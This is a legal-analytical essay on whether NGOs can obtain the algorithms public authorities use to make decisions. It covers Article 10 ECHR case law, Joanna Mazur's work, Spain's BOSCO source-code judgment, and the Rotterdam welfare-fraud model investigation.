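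Mazur accepts that the state owes only the "raw algorithm" and no analysis of how it works. This follows from the rule in *Guerra*, which the Grand Chamber confirmed in 2016, that states need not collect and disseminate information on their own initiative. The NGO would have to find experts to explain the algorithm. Her proposal therefore provides only the material for an explanation, and its value depends on who can afford to analyse it. An authority may be able to satisfy Article 10 by providing a bare formula, although the Court of Justice held in CK's case that this does not satisfy the duty to explain.

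*Magyar Helsinki* suggests another kind of request, which Mazur does not discuss. The Helsinki Committee asked the police how many times they had appointed each lawyer, to test for a pattern that no single appointment could reveal. An NGO could likewise ask the benefits office how many people of each nationality had applied and how many of them had lost points. It could then compare the rates for the two groups.

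Totals by nationality need not identify anyone, so they would raise fewer privacy concerns than the lawyers' names. This is an advantage because even Judges Nussberger and Keller, who agreed that Hungary had violated Article 10, thought the European Court of Human Rights had played down data protection. It may be harder to show that such totals are ready and available. The Hungarian police had complained in Hungary of a prohibitive workload, but nobody argued before the Court that disclosure would be particularly burdensome, and the judges treated the figures as available. An NGO could argue that the benefits office's totals are available too if the office records nationality, but Article 10 is unlikely to oblige the office to start recording it.

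### When the state may refuse

Even if a request meets the criteria, Article 10(2) allows the state to refuse it if the refusal has a basis in law, pursues one of the aims listed in that paragraph, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The aims include national security, public safety, preventing crime, and protecting the rights of others and confidential information. A refusal is necessary only if it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim, and the state's reasons must be relevant and sufficient.

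In the 2013 and 2016 cases, the ECtHR accepted that the governments' restrictions were prescribed by law and pursued a legitimate aim, but found that they were not necessary. In 2016 the Court held it against Hungary that its law, as the national courts interpreted it, left no room for a meaningful assessment of the NGO's freedom of expression. A statute that kept all source code secret without any weighing of interests would be open to the same objection.

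The benefits office would probably cite fraud and trade secrets. It might say that applicants who know the rules will manipulate their answers, or that the program belongs to the company that wrote it. After the Austrian judgment, a total refusal would be risky, so the office might have to release the scoring rules and withhold only the checks it uses to detect fraud. Mazur expects similar conflicts in health insurance and crime prevention, and leaves courts to set the limits in future judgments.

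States continue to rely on these exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10* guide lists a judgment of 4 December 2025 about Armenia, which had cited national security in refusing to give an NGO information about deaths in the country's armed forces between 1994 and 2014. Neither that case nor the Croatian one concerned an algorithm. Of the cases Mazur relies on, the Temelín decision is the closest comparison for a request for software, and the applicant lost.

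The European Court of Human Rights held in that case that Article 10 does not guarantee access to every technical detail of a power station's construction, because such details, unlike information about its environmental impact, are not of general interest. Mazur mentions this limit but treats the decision mainly as a breakthrough. A government lawyer would emphasize the limit much more, arguing that source code is a technical detail and that a published impact assessment gives the public the information it needs.

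An NGO would have good grounds for distinguishing its request from the Temelín case. The Temelín plans were for a version of the building that was never built, the association already had the documents on the changes, and it had not clearly shown how the refusal hindered it. Nuclear power stations also require very high security. Above all, the plans did not determine how the state treated anyone, whereas a 20-point deduction works much like a clause in a statute. But this last argument applies only to the parts of a program that affect decisions, and not, for example, to the code that stores files or checks passwords, so an NGO would do better to ask for the factors, weights and thresholds than for the whole program.

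In the Temelín case, the ECtHR also accepted the builder's trade secrets and contracts as reasons for refusal, which shows that a private company's involvement can complicate a request to the state. Mazur limits her argument to systems that the state uses, partly because of the conflict with intellectual property and partly because it is debatable how far Article 10 applies to private entities. Her argument would therefore not help anyone investigate the company that scored CK. It may also fail within the public sector, because an authority that rents its software may not hold the code and could then say that the information is neither ready nor available.

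Going to Strasbourg is also slow, since applicants must normally go through the national courts first. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union waited about four and a half years from its request to the judgment, the Helsinki Committee more than seven, and the Austrian association more than eight. By then an authority may have replaced the system an NGO asked about. The ECtHR awarded the Helsinki Committee 215 euros in damages and 8,875 euros in costs, and noted that the NGO had not asked it to order disclosure. The case law would be more useful to NGOs if national courts applied it, although the Polish ruling that partly inspired Mazur's article rested on national law.

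### Mazur's later work

Mazur developed the argument in her doctoral thesis at the University of Warsaw. According to *Joanna Mazur*, a profile by her research centre, DELab UW, she received the degree in 2021 and published the thesis as a book. The book, *An Algorithm as Public Information in European Law* (2021), is in Polish.

In the English summary of her thesis, *The Right to Access Information on Automated Decision-Making*, Mazur concludes that the ECtHR's criteria "do not exclude" treating an algorithm in the public sector as information. This modest claim describes the case law well, because the criteria allow a request for access to an algorithm but do not guarantee that it will succeed.

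EU law, by contrast, developed access to documents as a way of making the EU more democratic. The right therefore covers the official documents of the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and Article 42 of the Charter protects it in that form. Mazur concludes that an algorithm can be an official document in certain circumstances. She criticises EU law for not connecting access with Article 11 of the Charter, the counterpart of Article 10 of the Convention, because without that connection the ECtHR's recent case law has little influence on it. Her article *Can public access to documents support the transparency of automated decision-making?* (2021) also covers access to documents in EU law.

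The choice between Articles 11 and 42 of the Charter affects Mazur's example. Article 42 would let an NGO request an algorithm from an EU agency, but not from a national benefits office. Article 11 binds member states when they implement EU law, so it might cover an office that scores citizens of other member states, provided the Court of Justice interpreted it as the ECtHR interprets Article 10 of the Convention.

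## How courts have treated requests for public algorithms

Mazur was partly inspired by a Polish case in which an NGO won the kind of ruling she wanted, but under national law. Polish authorities used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they could get. Panoptykon, an NGO that works on surveillance and digital rights, asked for the rules the system used. On 5 April 2016, the Voivodship Administrative Court in Warsaw (case II SAB/Wa 1012/15) held that algorithms could be public information. According to Mazur, the court decided that, under Polish rules on public information, the authorities should reveal how the system classified people.

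The request closely fits Mazur's proposal, and the judgment supports her view that an algorithm is a kind of information. But the judgment also shows that an NGO may not need the Convention to get access to an algorithm.

When Mazur wrote, a second Polish dispute was pending over the System of Random Allocation of Cases, which assigns court cases to judges. She used this kind of system in a hypothetical request under the Convention, because a faulty allocation could threaten the right to a fair trial. In April 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that this algorithm was also public information, again under national law.

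### The BOSCO case

Spain's Supreme Court has issued a much more detailed judgment, which ended a case about BOSCO. This program of the ministry for ecological transition checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people at risk of energy poverty. According to the judgment, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the discount is 35% for "vulnerable" consumers and 50% for "severely vulnerable" ones. The income limit depends on the size of the household and may rise if, for example, a member has a disability or is a victim of gender violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

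People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks these details against official databases and displays one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The company then tells the applicant the result. No official reviews the result, and BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. Anyone who disagrees can complain to the consumer services.

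Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018 under stricter rules. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, a 2026 article by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), the authorities approved nearly 1.5 million recipients, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These figures don't show that the program was at fault, because the rules had changed and some people may never have applied. But several rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies. One was a retired widow who, in the FSFE's account, was entitled to the discount even if her income exceeded the limit.

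On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code of the version then in use, and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the national transparency council. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information because it was a program, not a "document" or "content". It also cited national security, public security, personal data and its own intellectual property, arguing that others might copy the application.

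In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. It rejected the security arguments, which the ministry had barely justified, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio received a functional analysis, which described what the program did and how, and a set of test cases, which listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

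Civio went to court to get the code and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge in Madrid held that the two documents were enough to see how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. In the judge's view, the regulations, not the program, determined whether a refusal was lawful, and a rejected applicant could always challenge it. The judge also said that BOSCO's being unable to check an applicant did not amount to a refusal, because the authorities then asked for more documents. However, the ministerial order quoted in the 2025 judgment requires the electricity company to reject the application in that situation.

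Both the judge and the Audiencia Nacional, which dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024, relied heavily on security arguments. A ministry official had warned that attackers could study the code for flaws nobody else knew about, and might then reach data on applicants' disabilities or on gender violence, break into connected databases, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code made any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

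Civio had also asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. The first court refused to consider this because Civio had raised it too late, and the Audiencia Nacional agreed. At the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, Civio narrowed the fallback to the part or line of code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the program applied the legal criteria. Civio did not need the fallback, because on 11 September 2025, almost seven years after the original request, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code.

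### How the Supreme Court weighed secrecy

Spain's transparency law allows an authority to restrict access if disclosure would harm any of twelve listed interests, including public security and intellectual property. Any restriction must be justified and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether a greater public or private interest favours access. The lower courts had treated public security and intellectual property almost as automatic grounds for refusal. The Supreme Court held that both had to be weighed against the reasons for disclosure in the particular case.

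The court accepted that copyright protects source code, even when a public authority wrote it. It did not accept Civio's argument that BOSCO fell outside copyright because the program translated the regulations into a formula and in practice became the rule that applied to each applicant. But the judges still found the ministry's interest weak. According to Civio, the ministry had cited only a risk of harm without explaining what the harm would be, and it owned the program to provide a public service, not to sell it.

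The judges agreed that disclosing code could carry security risks, but reasoned that if this general danger were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program. They thought that authorities could usually foresee such risks and design their software accordingly, and that outside experts might find flaws the authorities had missed. They cited the publication of the code of Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example. BOSCO's code also contained no personal data about applicants. The court dismissed three other interests the state had invoked, including economic and monetary policy, because the state gave no arguments for them.

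The judges weighed these interests against the importance of the information. BOSCO affected a social right of people in need, and its decisions were automatic and came without reasons. Unlike one official's mistake in a single file, an error in a program is repeated for everyone in the same position, which the court called a "multiplier effect". This comes close to Mazur's question of whether "I" is also a "we". The judges were concerned with errors in general, though they also described the ability to explain algorithms as a safeguard against discriminatory bias.

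The judgment's reach is less clear. Civio thinks it applies to any public program that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, reads it more narrowly because the court was asked only about BOSCO's code, though he expects the reasoning to influence other cases. He considers the state's ownership of the program one of the main reasons, perhaps the main one, that intellectual property did not prevent access. An authority will have a stronger argument for refusing access when a private company owns the software. The judges suggested that access could come with conditions to prevent unauthorised use or disclosure, which might allow a company's code to be examined too. But a secrecy condition could remove much of the benefit for an NGO that wants to inform the public.

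The reasoning may also be weaker for systems that only advise an official. Tahirí Moreno stresses that the lack of human involvement and the lack of reasons weighed heavily in Civio's favour. An authority whose staff review and explain each result could argue that the public needs the code less.

The transparency council denied Civio the code in 2019, but it changed its position during the dispute and withdrew from the case before the Supreme Court. The day before the BOSCO judgment, the court admitted an appeal in which the council itself seeks the source code of a program the Madrid region uses to draw lots for the boards that select civil servants.

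### Article 10 and national transparency law

The Supreme Court based Civio's right on Article 105(b) of the Spanish Constitution, which provides for access to administrative files, and on the 2013 transparency law. In Spain this right is constitutional but not fundamental, so it has less protection in the courts. The judges interpreted it in light of Article 10 of the Convention, Article 42 of the EU Charter and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights.

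The judges drew on Strasbourg case law to describe Civio as performing the functions of a "social watchdog", which strengthened its interest in obtaining the code. Anyone in Spain could have claimed the same right of access. Unlike the Strasbourg criteria, Spanish law does not require applicants to give a reason for a request, but a court can consider their reasons when it weighs the interests.

Civio would probably have won without this help. The transparency law already required a weighing of interests, and the Supreme Court had for years told authorities to interpret the exceptions strictly. Tahirí Moreno finds nothing new in how the judges applied these exceptions. Their decision to treat source code as public information was new. Mazur's argument also depends on treating it that way, but the judges did so under Spanish law.

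At EU level, *Breyer v REA* (C-135/22 P) went mostly against the applicant. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked the EU's research agency for documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project whose tests included software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the project partners' commercial interests. In 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider some of the documents but accepted much of the secrecy, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

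The General Court recognised a public interest in debating such technology but thought that publishing the project's results could satisfy it. The court decided the case under the EU's regulation on access to documents, not on the basis of freedom of expression, which is consistent with Mazur's later criticism that EU law keeps the two apart. The case is a poor test of her original proposal because iBorderCtrl was a research project with private partners, not a system that a state was already using to make decisions.

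The outcome of requests for source code varies between countries. According to the FSFE, a 2016 French law treats code as an administrative document that the state must release in some circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer for the foundation requested the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates, and the courts allowed parliament to withhold it. The app is not used to make decisions about its users, so the public interest in its code is much smaller than in BOSCO's.

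Some Spanish lawyers think the state should have to publish certain algorithms without waiting for a request. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, argues that an algorithm which determines an authority's decisions does the same job as a regulation, so the state should have to publish it too. He concedes that most Spanish scholars have rejected this view. One of them, Alejandro Huergo Lora, prefers to compare algorithms with individual administrative acts and considered the early rulings against Civio correct. If Boix Palop is right, public access should not depend on an NGO having the money and patience for a seven-year lawsuit.

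A court order does not guarantee access to the code. Civio was still waiting for it at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. Its earlier research had found that between 2015 and March 2025, central government breached transparency rulings 324 times and regional and local bodies did so 942 times. According to Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (2026), Civio was preparing new requests in August 2026 to challenge authorities that refuse to follow the BOSCO precedent. Its targets include algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

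### What disclosure reveals about discrimination

Civio found problems in BOSCO without the source code. It says in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that in 2019, the year of the council's order, it revealed significant errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount. It told the Supreme Court about two of them: the program refused the discount to widows, and it asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Civio wanted the code so it could check for more errors.

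Tahirí Moreno accepts that errors led to thousands of wrongful refusals, but he thinks the Supreme Court was mistaken to consider the code necessary. The criteria for the discount are fixed in law and leave no room for judgement. An applicant who meets them can prove it, and an official who compared the refusals with the applications would soon have noticed the errors. In his view, the real failings were that nobody checked the refusals or gave reasons for them.

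This is a good answer for an applicant who knows the rules and decides to complain, but less convincing for others, who may believe an unexplained refusal. The test cases also cover only the situations their writers thought of, and the functional analysis describes what the program is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. With the code, an expert could follow every path through the program, including combinations of circumstances that nobody tested.

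The errors in BOSCO were departures from the law, which anyone can find by comparing a program with the published regulations. Discrimination is harder to find this way, because a program may apply a rule correctly and still disadvantage one group, as the five-year rule did in the invented benefits office. In the widows' case, readers of the documents can at least infer that the error probably harmed mostly women, because most recipients of widow's and widower's pensions in Spain are women. But Civio would have needed BOSCO's results, broken down by sex, to compare the refusal rates of women and men.

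Source code reveals even less about a system that has learned from past cases. The code may contain only general instructions for learning, and the patterns the system applies come from the data. Boix Palop therefore argues that transparency for such systems must extend to the training data and all available technical parameters. Civio found this problem in a skin cancer detection system trained almost exclusively on data from white people. The system missed one in three melanomas and mistook one in five harmless moles for cancer. Someone who read only the code would have had no reason to suspect that the system might work worse on darker skin.

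An investigation in Rotterdam shows how much more journalists can establish when they have the data. In March 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of a model the city had used from 2017 to 2021 to predict welfare fraud. The model used 315 variables to give each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score, and the city used the scores to choose whom to investigate. The reporters obtained the code, the trained model and its training data, which covered 12,707 people the city had previously investigated.

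Because the reporters had the model, they could change one characteristic of an invented person, keep the others the same, and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. The training data let them examine where these patterns came from and construct realistic profiles for their tests. The code alone would have shown them how the city trained the model, but not how the model scored people with particular characteristics.

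Rotterdam's training data also held intimate details about people on welfare. The Spanish Supreme Court could dismiss privacy concerns fairly easily because BOSCO's code contained no personal data, but an NGO that asks for training data cannot rely on that argument. It may have to accept anonymised records or totals for each group, or ask the authority to let it test the model without seeing the data.

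Regulators can also enforce data protection law against a whole system, which Mazur did not consider. Tahirí Moreno reports that Spain's data protection authority penalised the ministry for running BOSCO without a proper right to human intervention (Article 22 of the GDPR), without an impact assessment (Article 35) and without telling applicants that a program was deciding about them (Article 13). The authority could establish these breaches without publishing any code, but its decision did not enable the public to check how BOSCO treats different groups.
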